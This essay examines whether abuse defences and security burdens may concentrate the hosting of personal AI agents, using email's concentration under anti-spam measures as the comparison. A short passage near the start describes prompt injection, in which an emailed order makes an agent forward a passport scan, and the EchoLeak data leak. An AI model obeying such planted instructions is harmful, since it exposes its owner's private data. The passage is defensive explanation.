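# Security pressures toward centralized hosting of personal AI agents

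## What a personal AI agent is and why its host matters

A personal AI agent is software built on a language model that acts for one person across their accounts, files and websites. A chatbot can help draft an email, but an agent can carry the whole task through. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the example of an agent that can receive a coworker's message, work out what its owner might want to say and send the reply. The main products of late 2026 differ in where they run. OpenClaw is an open-source program that people install on their own machines. Muse, which Meta released in the United States on September 8, and dots, which OpenAI released on September 29, run on the companies' servers.

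The operator of a personal agent is whoever runs it, either a company or the user. The operator answers for the agent's traffic when a website's owner complains. Email has long offered the same choice of host. Anyone may set up a mail server, but defences against spam made small servers hard to run, and a few providers now hold much of the world's mail. Hosting of personal agents may or may not become similarly concentrated. The outcome matters to users because a company that runs an agent can usually read what the agent reads and can switch it off. It also matters to regulators, who would have to deal with either a handful of companies or millions of households.

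### One errand and four layers

Suppose an airline emails a passenger to say their flight is cancelled, and the passenger's agent books another. Meta and OpenAI both advertise this kind of errand. Meta's *Introducing Muse* mentions booking travel, and CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements among the tasks for dots.

The agent software, which is the program around the model, first logs in to the mailbox with a stored credential. It fetches the airline's message and passes the text to the model, along with the owner's instructions and anything in its memory about seats and departure times. The model returns a next step, such as opening the rebooking page. The agent software carries out that step in a browser, sends the resulting page back to the model, and repeats this process until it has a new booking or a question for the owner. New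 America's *AI Agents and Memory* calls the part that plans and sequences the steps the "orchestrator", and counts memory, login credentials and a lasting user profile as separate parts around the model.

The weak point in this loop is that the model receives the owner's instructions and the stranger's email as one run of text, and nothing reliably marks which words it should follow. An attacker can email an order to forward the passenger's passport scan, and the model may act on it. In this attack, called prompt injection, an agent reads text planted in a page, message or file and wrongly treats it as an instruction. New America describes the Echoleak case, in which a prompt hidden in an email caused an agent to leak private information from earlier conversations.

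The model, the agent software, the browser with its network address, and the stored credentials and memory can each be hosted on the owner's machine or on someone else's.

The network address is the least obvious of these, but it matters a good deal. When the agent opens the airline's page, the request comes from the address of whatever machine runs the browser. That is the same address the passenger uses if the browser runs on the passenger's laptop, but not if it runs in a data centre. Gradient, which has invested in teams that build browser agents, explains in *why web authentication breaks for ai agents* that an agent's requests can come from cloud machines on several continents. Systems that score addresses by past conduct assume that a user has a stable location, and some login checks flag an account that appears to travel too far too quickly.

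Credentials and memory are the layer where a breach would do the most harm. Muse keeps them on an isolated virtual machine in Meta's cloud, along with the agent and its browser. Meta says that Muse can use a password without seeing it, and that a separate program, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. OpenAI's dots have a broadly similar design. According to *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026), each one works from its own cloud computer and can reach more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins.

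| Layer | OpenClaw on a home machine | Muse | dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Usually remote, from a provider the user picks | Muse Spark, remote | GPT-6 Astra, remote |
| Agent software | User's machine | Virtual machine in Meta's cloud | OpenAI's cloud computer |
| Browser and network address | User's machine and home connection | Meta's cloud | OpenAI's cloud, or the owner's laptop with permission |
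| Credentials and memory | User's machine | Virtual machine in Meta's cloud | OpenAI's cloud, with apps connected through its plugins |

A self-hosted agent is one whose software runs on a machine the user controls, even if the model it calls is remote, as it normally is. A hosted agent runs for the user on a company's servers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models on their own machines and sell access over the network. Other developers publish models that anyone may download, but the more capable ones are large. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion parameters, far more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory, so many people who use it also rent access. Cloudflare, which delivers and screens traffic for many websites, now offers the model to people building agents on its platform, according to a March 2026 notice in its *Browser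 Run*.

An OpenClaw user who rebooks a flight from a laptop at home still typically sends the text of the airline's email to an AI company. The software, the browser, the passwords and the agent's memory stay on the laptop, but the model's provider can read what passes through the model and can close the user's account. The airline sees a visit from a home connection and has no direct way of knowing whose model chose the clicks.

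The two kinds of agent overlap. In January 2026 Cloudflare published a way to run OpenClaw on Cloudflare's machines, which it described as a way to "self-host an AI personal assistant" without new hardware. The user controls the software, but Cloudflare owns the computer and the address. Hosted agents can also work on the user's own computer. dots can work directly on the owner's laptop, and The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* describes a ChatGPT desktop app that uses local files and apps. It is often more useful to ask where each layer sits than whether the whole agent is self-hosted.

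### Concentration and centralization

Concentration is the share of users, domains or traffic that the largest providers hold, whereas centralization is a kind of power. The most useful definition of centralization for agents comes from Nottingham's *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518), an informational memo in the series that also includes the internet's technical standards. It defines centralization as a situation in which one body or a few have the exclusive ability to watch, capture or control how an internet function runs and is used, or to charge rent for it.

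Either can occur without the other. A large mobile operator may have many customers, but in most places they can switch to a rival or use two operators at once. Nottingham treats that freedom as a core check on centralization. The domain name system, which turns names into network addresses, is the reverse case. Many organisations run its servers, but they all depend on one coordinated root.

A company's power over personal agents may not match its share of hosting. If Meta ran half of all personal agents but users could move their memory, logins and preferences to another host in an afternoon, Meta would have rather little power. If every agent ran at home but websites admitted only agents listed in one company's registry, that company could shut anyone out even though no host had a large share.

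A host can also give up some of its power over an agent and keep the rest. Meta has announced a version of Muse, planned for later in 2026, that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds. If that works as described, Meta would no longer be able to observe the agent's data, but it could still refuse service or raise the price.

### How defences against abuse could move agents to large hosts

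The argument that personal agents will follow email has five links:

1. Abuse is cheap to send, and its cost falls on whoever receives it.
2. The receiver cannot judge each request, so it judges the operator behind the request.
3. A good reputation costs less per user for a large operator than for a small one.
4. A small operator has no remedy when a receiver wrongly refuses its traffic.
5. Users therefore move to large hosts.

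Nottingham describes how spam contributed to concentration in email. As anti-spam mechanisms grew more complex, running one's own server became onerous, and people handed the job to third parties with the expertise. The same argument about agents needs separate evidence for each step, and it fails if any step is false.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) makes a detailed case for the first link. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), the company lists 14 problems that agents create for websites, from disputed purchases to articles read without an ad view, and argues that the sites bear nearly all the cost. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic reaching sites on the company's network is now automated. That is weak evidence of abuse, since automated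 traffic includes search engine crawlers and other welcome bots, and Cloudflare sells tools for screening this traffic and charging it for access. Stronger evidence would compare what a fraudulent order costs the merchant with what the abuser spends on model fees and computing time. The link weakens if abusive agents are expensive to run in bulk or if sites can charge them for entry.

Website owners ask where a request came from largely because they cannot reliably tell good requests from bad ones. Cloudflare argues that a hosted agent stands between the user and the site, so the site no longer learns about the user directly but must still decide whether to trust the agent. Cloudflare limits this argument to agents hosted away from the user's device and treats local ones, such as OpenClaw, separately. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, points out that the identity systems now being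 built can establish which agent is making a request but not whether the site should let it in.

Blocks on whole operators support the second link, and some websites blocked Muse and dots in autumn 2026. Tools that target individual accounts are evidence against it. Cloudflare's customers already have one called the Hashed User ID, a code that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without blocking the others. If sites come to rely on such codes, and can trust whoever assigns them, the operator's name will matter less.

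The third link, the claim about reputation, rests partly on how costs are shared among users. A reputation system admits or refuses traffic based on its source's past conduct. Keeping a good reputation has fixed costs, because someone must register the agent, watch for misuse and answer complaints. If F is the yearly fixed cost, c is the extra cost of each user and n is the number of users, the cost per user is F/n + c. With an invented F of $50,000, a host with a million users would spend five cents per user on fixed costs, while a household with one agent would pay the full $50,000. The claim holds if F is large and c stays roughly flat as n grows. It fails if registration only requires publishing a free cryptographic key, or if c rises steeply because a large host attracts more abusers, whose conduct counts against its other users.

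Wrongful refusal, the blocking of a legitimate sender or agent, can happen to an operator of any size. The fourth link holds only if the consequences are worse for small operators. When a large mail server decides that a small one's messages are unwanted, Nottingham writes, the small one suffers a significant loss of function and has "little recourse". Testing the link for agents would require data on how often sites refuse well-behaved agents, by size of operator, and how many of those refusals are reversed on request. A working appeals procedure would count against the link. An easy workaround would also count against it to a degree, and the passenger with the cancelled flight has one, since they can still rebook by hand on the airline's page.

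The move to large hosts is probably the hardest link to test, because people also choose large hosts for other reasons. Few people run their own calendar or photo server, even though no reputation system stops them. Muse is free for most of what people need and answers in WhatsApp. A rising share for Meta and OpenAI would therefore be weak evidence that abuse defences caused the shift. Stronger evidence would be users giving up self-hosted agents soon after websites refused them, or self-hosting continuing for work on local files but disappearing for work on the open web. Users could also move only partway, keeping the software and memory at home and renting a browser with a well-regarded network address, which would concentrate only that layer.

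### The second route: security as too much work

Agents could also end up with large hosts even if no website refuses their requests, because keeping an agent secure may be too much work for one person. Cloudflare, which sells agent hosting, says the work includes installing dependencies, managing updates, and configuring identity and secrets. Prompt injection is a further threat, and most owners have no way to test for it. Nottingham notes that professionally administered services often have a reputation for better security and availability, but that at scale a minor flaw can have broad consequences.

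The case for this route would be stronger if attackers broke into self-hosted agents more often than hosted ones through late updates, exposed control panels or careless settings. It would be weaker if the same planted instructions worked equally well against both, or if self-hosted software came to update and secure itself without its owner's help. Even strong evidence that self-hosted agents suffer more break-ins would only show a need for professional hosting, which a small firm or a cooperative could provide. Security would favor a few very large hosts only if it kept improving with size, for instance because a company that watches millions of agents spots a new attack sooner than one that watches a thousand.

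## How email receivers judge a sender

A large mail provider judges a small mail server partly by its technical settings and partly by its past conduct. Anyone can easily get the settings right, but a small sender can take months to build a record of good conduct. The comparison between email and personal agents depends mostly on that record.

Suppose a locksmith runs a mail server for the domain locksmith.example, on a machine rented from a hosting company, and emails an invoice to a customer's Gmail address. The server looks up which machines accept mail for Gmail, connects to one and sends the invoice using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). It gives its own name, a return address for failure notices, the customer's address and then the message, including the From line the customer will see. SMTP dates from 1982, and Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues point out in *Not that Simple*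 (2022) that security was not a priority then.

Google's server can return a numbered error, which means either that the sender should try again later or that the rejection is final. Google may also accept the invoice but put it in the spam folder. Deliverability, the chance that a legitimate message reaches the inbox, therefore depends on where the message is placed as well as whether it is accepted.

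### The machine's address

When the connection opens, Google's server has only the sender's network address. It can check the address against a blocklist, a list of addresses that someone has linked to spam. Organisations such as Spamhaus publish blocklists, and some providers keep private ones. Public lists miss a fair amount of spam. Holzbauer and colleagues bought expired domains and collected 6,772 unsolicited emails sent to them. The four public blocklists they consulted flagged about two-thirds of the emails.

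An IP address can also lose reputation because of what other people do. Google's *Email sender guidelines* warn that when several senders share an address, each sender's activity affects the reputation of them all. Some receivers block whole ranges of neighbouring addresses. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024), a study of traffic sent through other people's home connections, quotes a rejection notice telling the sender that part of their internet provider's network is on a blocklist.

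The same study shows why receivers resort to this. Spammers use proxy services that route their traffic through many households, and they can quickly switch to a new address, often at a different internet provider. Banning one address therefore barely affects such a spammer, but it harms an honest person who runs a mail server at home. Microsoft warns in its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* that it may not accept connections from dynamic addresses, which change over time and which many households have. The locksmith avoids that problem by renting a server, but then has the hosting company's other customers as neighbours.

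Google also looks up the address's reverse DNS record, which gives a name for the address, and requires that name to lead back to the same address. Whoever controls the address range controls this record, so the locksmith has to set it through the hosting company, while a spammer using a stranger's home connection usually cannot change it. Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* ask for a name that reflects the sender's own domain and does not look automatically assigned. According to *Email Deliverability News 2026* (2026), a round-up from the email-testing company Unspam, Spamhaus began requiring matching reverse DNS for every sending address in November 2026.

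### Three checks on the domain

SMTP itself doesn't stop a fraudster's machine from using locksmith.example in its return address. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014) describes the usual remedy, in which the locksmith publishes a list of the machines allowed to send mail for the domain. Google's server looks up the list for the domain in the return address and checks whether the connecting machine is on it.

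DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) uses a signature instead. The locksmith's server signs each message with a private key, and Google's server checks the signature against a public key the locksmith has published. Google requires a key of at least 1,024 bits and recommends 2,048. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) defines DKIM as a way for the signing domain's owner to claim "some responsibility" for a message. The signature can survive forwarding if nobody alters the message on the way. SPF often fails after forwarding because the forwarding machine is not on the original sender's list.

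Neither check covers the From line. A fraudster can register fraud.example, pass SPF and DKIM for that domain, and still send the customer an invoice that appears to come from locksmith.example. The current version of a third standard, DMARC, therefore requires SPF or DKIM to succeed for a domain that matches the From line (*Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, edited by Herr and Levine, 2026). Strict matching requires identical domains, while relaxed matching also accepts mail.locksmith.example for locksmith.example. The locksmith can publish a preference for whether receivers should treat failing messages as usual, quarantine them or reject them, but receivers are free to ignore it.

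### Complaints and content

Authentication lets Google link the invoice to the sending history of the domain as well as the address. The main published measure of a sender's behavior is the complaint rate, the share of messages that recipients report as spam. Google calculates this rate daily and tells senders to keep it below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%.

Yahoo's limit is also 0.3%, but it counts only mail that reached the inbox. Suppose a sender's 1,000 messages draw two complaints. If all the messages reached the inbox, the rate is 0.2%. If Yahoo put 800 of them in the spam folder, the rate is 1%. A sender whose mail already goes to spam can therefore exceed the limit with fewer complaints.

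Content filters examine the message itself. A common type compares the message's words with those in earlier spam and legitimate mail, and calculates which it more closely resembles. Google warns senders against hidden text and misleading display names, and says mail from someone in the recipient's contacts is less likely to go to spam.

In the spam traffic that *Shining Light into the Tunnel* examined, receiving servers rejected 76% of the connections that had transmitted a message. Content filters accounted for 69.49% of the delivery failures, blocklisted addresses for 30.19% and failed authentication for 0.31%. The figures probably understate the effect of blocklists, since they leave out connections that ended before the spammer could transmit anything.

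### The bulk-sender rules

In February 2024, Google and Yahoo made many of these checks a condition of normal delivery. Google asks every sender for SPF or DKIM, valid forward and reverse DNS, an encrypted connection, standard formatting and a complaint rate below 0.3%. Bulk senders face stricter rules. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines them as those who send close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google counts mail from all of a domain's subdomains together, and permanently treats a domain as a bulk sender once it reaches the threshold.

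Yahoo applies similar rules but gives no number for how much mail makes someone a bulk sender. DMARCguard, an email authentication company, quotes Yahoo's definition of a bulk sender as one "sending a significant volume of mail". Microsoft followed in May 2025 with rules, announced in *Outlook.com New Requirements for High‐Volume Senders*, for its consumer services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail.

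| Rule for bulk senders | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | About 5,000 messages a day | No published number | 5,000 messages a day |
| SPF and DKIM | Both | Both | Both must pass |
| DMARC | Record required; From line must match SPF or DKIM domain | Must pass | Must pass |
| Complaint rate | Below 0.1%, never 0.3% | Below 0.3% of inbox mail | No figure in the rules |
| Unsubscribing | One click for marketing mail, honoured within 48 hours | One click for marketing mail, honoured within two days | Working link recommended |

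Google began enforcing the rules more strictly in November 2025, with more temporary and permanent rejections. A bulk sender that lacks authentication, valid DNS records or encryption now risks having its mail rejected or sent to spam. A bulk sender whose complaint rate exceeds 0.3% loses access to mitigation, Google's term for help with delivery problems, until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days.

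Microsoft first planned to send failing messages to the junk folder and reject them later. An update to *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025) announced a change to this plan on April 29, a few days before the rules took effect. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* now describes outright rejection, but its policy page still lists the junk folder as the first step.

With ten invoices a day, the locksmith is far below any of these thresholds and has fewer written rules to follow, but may find it harder to get help. Google says that only bulk senders who meet all its requirements are eligible for mitigation. Read literally, that excludes a small sender with perfect settings, though Google may only have meant to exclude bulk senders who break the rules. Microsoft's policy page, by contrast, directs any sender who follows its policies and still has trouble to a support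 team.

### Why authentication does not show that mail is wanted

Spammers can buy a domain, list their machines under SPF, sign their messages with DKIM and publish a DMARC record, and their mail will pass all three checks. A pass shows that the domain's owner authorised the message. Herr and Levine caution that it does not guarantee that delivery would be "safe or desirable". Microsoft tells authenticated senders who still draw spam reports that "user perception still matters".

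Some invented figures show how little a pass may change. Suppose 1,000 new senders appear in an address range with a bad history, and only 2% of them are honest. Suppose also that 95% of honest senders and 80% of spammers pass authentication. Then 19 of the 20 honest senders pass, along with 784 of the 980 spammers. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a sender who passes is honest is

P(honest | pass) = (0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.80) ≈ 2.4%.

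Passing authentication raises the chance that the sender is honest from 2% to 2.4%. A failure would be more informative, since it would lower the chance to about 0.5%. The share of honest senders in the range matters much more than the pass. If half the new senders there were honest, a pass would raise the chance from 50% to about 54%. The result also depends on how many spammers have adopted authentication. If only 10% of spammers passed, a pass in the range where 2% of new senders are honest would raise the chance to 16%.

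Authentication is still useful, because it lets a receiver build up a record under a name that others cannot easily forge. But building that record takes the locksmith a long time. If a sender's true complaint rate is p, the probability of seeing no complaints in n messages is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is roughly 3/p (the rule of three). A sender therefore needs about 1,000 messages without a complaint to show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 0.3%. That takes a hundred days at ten messages a day, but under five hours for a company that sends 5,000 a day.

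A single complaint raises the requirement to about 1,580 messages, or 158 days for the locksmith. Google's stricter target of 0.1% would take about 3,000 messages without a complaint, or most of a year. These figures assume that each message is an independent test and that recipients report spam. Receivers may be able to decide sooner because they can also use other signals, such as whether people reply.

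These sums add to the cost argument for large hosts. Building a reputation also requires sending a lot of email, and a household sends little. A new customer of a large mail provider can send from addresses that already have a long record. Someone who starts alone has to build that record over time, and a single bad day along the way can undo much of the progress.

Receivers have long been advised to treat unknown senders with suspicion. *RFC 5863 DKIM DEVOPS*, a 2010 guide from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most email standards, includes a grid that combines the recent risk of a stream of mail with longer-term trust in the organisation behind it. At medium risk, a sender with low trust counts as "unknown" and gets a strong filter, but the receiver should accept a highly trusted organisation's mail and contact the organisation about the problem.

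Some senders try to fake a good record by running networks of accounts that open and answer one another's messages, so that a new domain appears to have interested readers. Unspam reports that Validity, an email data company, launched a blocklist in September 2026 with more than a million domains that had done this. Faking also hurts honest newcomers, because it gives receivers a reason to discount the first friendly replies a new domain gets.

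### A careful operator who gave up

The best-known complaint from a small operator is Carlos Fenollosa's *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years* (2022). Fenollosa began in 1999 with a server at home and paid extra for a fixed IP address. When he found that most mail servers refused residential IP addresses, he moved to a rented virtual server, but he still had delivery problems.

He set up SPF, DKIM, DMARC, reverse DNS and encryption. He enrolled in Microsoft's and Google's monitoring programmes for senders, and scored ten out of ten on a public testing site. He also tried new servers, filled in the providers' request forms and contacted the administrators of some blocklists. By his account, he had used his latest address only for personal mail for ten years and had never sent spam from it. In September 2022 he gave up and switched his domain's email to a large provider.

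Fenollosa blames public and private blocklists. He argues that filtering millions of messages a minute by content takes huge computing power, so large providers save money by deleting mail from some address ranges unread. His case does not fully agree with the arithmetic above, because even one message a day would add up to more than 3,600 over ten clean years, which should be plenty. If his account is right, receivers either ignored his record or let his neighbours' records override it, and a small operator cannot fix either problem by waiting.

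His evidence has gaps. He does not say how many messages went missing, and he could not inspect the private blocklists he blames. He also accuses large providers of using spam as an excuse to stifle competition, then partly withdraws the accusation in a footnote.

Other small operators still run their own mail, including LWN, a news site about Linux and free software. In *Forwarding services*, daroc (2026), an LWN editor, writes that this brings "some challenges" but gives LWN fine control over its notification emails and how it handles failed deliveries. The editor hopes LWN will not have to rely on an outside forwarding service but does not rule it out. LWN is an established publication with many readers, so its experience may not apply to a household. Published accounts are also a poor guide to how common delivery problems are, because people whose mail arrives have little reason to write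 about it.

VADOSWARE's *Self-Hosted email is the hardest it's ever been, but also the easiest* (2022), a reply to Fenollosa, argues that new software has made running a mail server much easier, while getting its mail accepted has become harder. The post suggests sending outgoing mail through a company that specialises in keeping its sending addresses trusted. The owner's mailbox and archive then stay at home, and only outgoing delivery depends on the company's reputation.

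Receivers also refuse mail from senders with good records. Unspam reports that for about a week in late February 2026, Outlook.com rejected mail from long-standing authenticated senders, with error messages citing the reputation of their addresses. Microsoft acknowledged on its support site that it was temporarily rejecting some addresses at higher rates. Those rejections had largely stopped within days, whereas Fenollosa describes years of failed attempts to get his mail accepted.

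### His proposed remedies

Fenollosa does not want receivers to stop filtering. He makes five proposals:

1. Keep the existing spam filters and the signals that feed them.
2. Replace permanent bans with bans that grow after each offence, from ten minutes to a day, a week and a month.
3. Stop blocking whole ranges for the conduct of one address.
4. Send the operator a daily notice of discarded mail.
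5. Give legitimate senders a way to appeal, even if it involves paperwork or a fee.

Fenollosa says that only the appeals would need human work. The growing bans would help someone who inherits an address from a spammer, but would do little against spammers who change address after every ban. Receivers block ranges because of those spammers, so adopting the third proposal on its own would let more spam through. Daily notices would have helped Fenollosa learn what was happening to his mail, but spammers could also use them to learn which of their addresses no longer worked.

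Charging a fee for appeals looks more promising. An honest operator would pay once for an address they keep for years, while a spammer would have to pay again for each new one. The fee would have to deter someone who expects to profit from a few days of sending, yet still be affordable for a household. Someone would also have to review the appeals, and a large provider has little to gain from doing so for a server that sends ten messages a day.

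### What researchers have measured

Holzbauer and colleagues studied whether small mail servers could cope with the growing number of email standards. Between July 2020 and October 2021, they asked volunteers to send one message to eleven test addresses, each with a different configuration. Two of the addresses, for example, used a server that rejected the first delivery attempt. The researchers used the pattern of arrivals to determine what each sending server could do. After filtering, they had 4,660 emails from 622 people using 436 providers, most of them small.

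Greylisting is a spam defence that refuses the first attempt to deliver a message. Proper mail servers try again after a few minutes, but many spam programs do not. All but 4 of the 436 providers tried again, so greylisting barely harmed regular delivery. The paper's abstract says it cut spam by "roughly half", but the detailed results give 36.9%. *Not that simple* (2023), Holzbauer's summary on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, also uses the lower figure, rounded to 37%. Requiring an encrypted connection cut spam by more than 65%, but it would have blocked mail from about one regular provider in ten.

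The results suggest that small operators can handle the basics of delivery, although the researchers recruited partly through mailing lists for network operators and a self-hosting forum, where skilled people are easy to find. The researchers also say that adding new security features takes small operators a disproportionate amount of work. The study did not measure whether messages would reach the inbox or the spam folder. The messages went to the researchers' own servers, and SPF, DKIM and DMARC were outside the study's scope, so the results don't show how Gmail would have treated the same senders.

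*Forward Pass* (2023) comes closer, although it is about the security of email forwarding. To prepare their experiment, the researchers sent legitimate messages from their own domains to accounts at 16 major providers. They found that some services, including Gmail and Outlook, marked mail from new domains as spam until recipients had interacted with it enough, even though the messages passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. After the researchers marked those messages "not spam" by hand, all their legitimate mail reached the inbox.

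That is direct evidence that authentication alone may not get a new sender's mail into the inbox, and that recipients can fix the problem. The researchers owned the receiving accounts, so they could move every message out of spam. The locksmith's customers would first have to find the invoice in their spam folder, and they may not know to look there. The researchers did not report what share of messages went to spam at first, or compare small senders with large ones.

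A better test would send the same wanted messages from new and old domains, on home, rented and large-provider addresses, and follow them for several months. The large providers already have most of the data, but senders see little of it. Unspam notes that Google's new reporting tool has no dashboards for domain and address reputation. It also notes that in July 2026 Microsoft stopped telling senders how often their mail hit its spam traps, the unused addresses that catch careless or abusive senders. In March 2026 authors at Comcast, Google and the marketing company Iterable proposed a format for providers to report how much of a sender's mail reached the inbox. The proposal is an individual draft, not a standard.

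## How far email hosting has concentrated, and why

The share of popular domains that run their own mail server has roughly halved since 2016, and Google and Microsoft now receive mail for more than a third of popular domains. Owners of less popular domains use a much wider range of hosts. Public records establish this fairly well, but they contain little about why owners moved. Spam defences are one of several plausible reasons.

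### What mail records reveal

When a customer replies to the locksmith's invoice, the customer's mail server looks up the mail exchanger (MX) records for locksmith.example in the domain name system. Each MX record names a machine that accepts mail for the domain and gives it a preference number. The sending server tries the machine with the lowest number first. A record naming aspmx.l.google.com means Google receives the mail, while one naming mail.locksmith.example suggests the locksmith runs the server. Anyone can look up these records, so one researcher can classify hundreds of thousands of domains a day.

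*Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) shows that the server name in a domain's MX record can mislead about who hosts its email. The record for gsipartners.com named a machine under that company's own domain, but the machine's address belonged to Google and its greeting gave the name mx.google.com. Mistakes like this make self-hosting look more common than it is. The researchers looked first at the security certificate each mail server presented, then at its greeting, and used the name in the MX record only as a last resort. On 200 random .com domains with distinct MX records, this method identified the right provider for 194, while the names alone gave the right answer for 79. On 200 popular domains the results were much closer, at 196 and 186.

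An MX record shows only the first machine to receive a message. Companies such as Proofpoint and Mimecast filter mail for spam and fraud, then forward it to the customer's own server or to another host. A domain that looks outsourced may therefore keep its mailboxes in-house.

### Popular domains

*Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) has the longest series. Berezin runs an email measurement project at the company Live Direct Marketing that takes daily DNS snapshots of a list of the million most popular domains and matches their MX records against about 310 provider patterns. In 2016, 44.6% of the domains with MX records ran their own mail server. By July 18, 2026, when a snapshot typically had about 659,000 such domains, 22.4% did. Google received mail for 21.8% of them, Microsoft for 16.8%, and Proofpoint, the next named provider, for 1.9%.

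Part of the fall may come from a change in the list, since Berezin's figures before 2022 use the Alexa ranking of popular sites and later ones use Tranco, which has a somewhat different mix of domains. Any popularity list also gains and loses domains over time, so a falling share could mean that owners closed their servers or that newly popular domains never had any.

Liu and colleagues avoided both problems by following the same domains throughout. Their main set contains 93,538 domains that stayed in the Alexa top million from June 2017 to June 2021. The self-hosted share in this set fell from 11.7% to 7.9%, while Google's share rose from 26.2% to 28.5% and Microsoft's from 7.9% to 10.8%.

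The two studies disagree widely on the level of self-hosting. Berezin's figure is 44.6% in 2016, while Liu and colleagues' is 11.7% in 2017. Berezin relies on machine names and acknowledges that a filter running under the customer's own name looks just like self-hosting. Liu and colleagues' checks would catch many such cases. Their domains had also stayed popular for four years, so they may belong to more established organisations. The studies are closer on the rate of decline, with the self-hosted share shrinking by about 9% a year in Liu and colleagues' set and about 7% a year in Berezin's. A halving over ten years is believable, but the true share of popular domains that still host their own mail is probably well below 22.4%.

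Liu and colleagues also traced where 5,297 domains went after they stopped self-hosting between 2017 and 2021. More than a quarter went to Google or Microsoft, which together gained more of these domains than the rest of the hundred largest providers combined. If the numbers in their diagram follow the order of its labels, 990 went to Microsoft, 518 went to Google, and another 1,553 had no mail server that answered a scan in 2021. Some of those 1,553 may not have changed host, since the scans sometimes missed working servers. The self-hosted total fell by only about 3,500, so roughly 1,750 domains appear to have moved to self-hosting.

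Ruohonen (2020), in *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery*, pooled a week of Alexa lists from November 2019 and found about 2.1 million domains with MX records, of which about 24% had at least one record pointing to Google or Microsoft. In a comment under the 2026 article, Berezin compares this with the current 38.6% and infers growth of roughly two percentage points a year. That inference is doubtful because the two companies already held 34.1% of Liu and colleagues' domains in 2017 and 39.3% in 2021, slightly more than Berezin found five years later. The samples differ too much to be combined into one trend. Growth within Liu and colleagues' fixed set of domains, about 1.3 points a year, is a safer estimate.

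### Domains of every kind

Popular domains are unusual, but *State of Email DNS 2026* (Rob, 2026), written for the DNS data company DNSArchive, counted 30.3 million domains of all kinds. Google received mail for 11.97% of them and Microsoft for 9.60%. The article is inconsistent about whether Google's figure includes an older set of Google machine names. If it does not, their combined share would be about 24% instead of 22%. Rob also describes the mail service of GoDaddy, a large seller of domain names and web hosting, as resold Microsoft 365. Counting GoDaddy's 4.5% as Microsoft's would raise Microsoft's share above 14%.

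Liu and colleagues found even less self-hosting in a random sample of 580,537 .com domains in June 2021. Only 1,836 of the domains, or about 0.3%, hosted their own mail. GoDaddy handled mail for 29.0%, Google for 9.4%, and Microsoft for 5.8%. Many small owners seem to use whatever mail service comes with their website, rather than having given up a server of their own.

Concentration varies a lot between national domains. *From Diversity to Dominance* (Seijsener, 2025), a student research project at the University of Amsterdam, examined nearly complete lists of domains for five European countries. In January 2025 the five largest mail hosts handled mail for 70.1% of Estonian domains, 66.0% of French, 61.0% of Swedish, 42.3% of Swiss and 29.1% of Slovak ones. Google and Microsoft together handled between 5% and 18%, depending on the country.

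Seijsener describes the leading host in each country as local, which fits Zone in Estonia, Hostpoint in Switzerland and OVH in France. It fits Sweden less well, because the project elsewhere links the Swedish leader, one.com, to Danish and Norwegian hosting. The counts include parked domains, which are registered but unused, and the number of French domains with MX records fell by more than 360,000 in a year for reasons Seijsener could not find. Microsoft's growth is clearer, as its count of domains in Estonia, Switzerland and Sweden nearly doubled between 2020 and 2025.

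Dependence on American email providers varies by country. In Liu and colleagues' data, Google and Microsoft received mail for 65% of popular Brazilian domains. Local companies led in China and Russia. Tencent had 41% of the Chinese domains and Yandex had 32% of the Russian ones, according to a university article on the same research (Patringenaru, 2021).

| Domains counted | Date | Google | Microsoft | Together |
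|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2.1 million popular domains | November 2019 | – | – | 24% |
| 93,538 domains popular since 2017 | June 2021 | 28.5% | 10.8% | 39% |
| 3,496 US government domains | June 2021 | 9.6% | 32.1% | 42% |
| 580,537 random .com domains | June 2021 | 9.4% | 5.8% | 15% |
| Five European national domains | January 2025 | – | – | 5–18% |
| 30.3 million domains of all kinds | May 2026 | 12.0% | 9.6% | 22% |
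| About 659,000 popular domains | July 2026 | 21.8% | 16.8% | 39% |

### Email against the merger thresholds

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, they square each company's percentage share and add the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market with thousands of equal companies scores close to zero. With Berezin's figures for popular domains, Google and Microsoft contribute

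21.8² + 16.8² = 475.2 + 282.2 ≈ 757.

Each self-hosted domain counts as its own tiny provider and adds almost nothing to the index. The remaining 39% of domains use hosts with shares of at most 1.9% each, which add at most 39 × 1.9 ≈ 74 points. The full index is therefore at most about 830.

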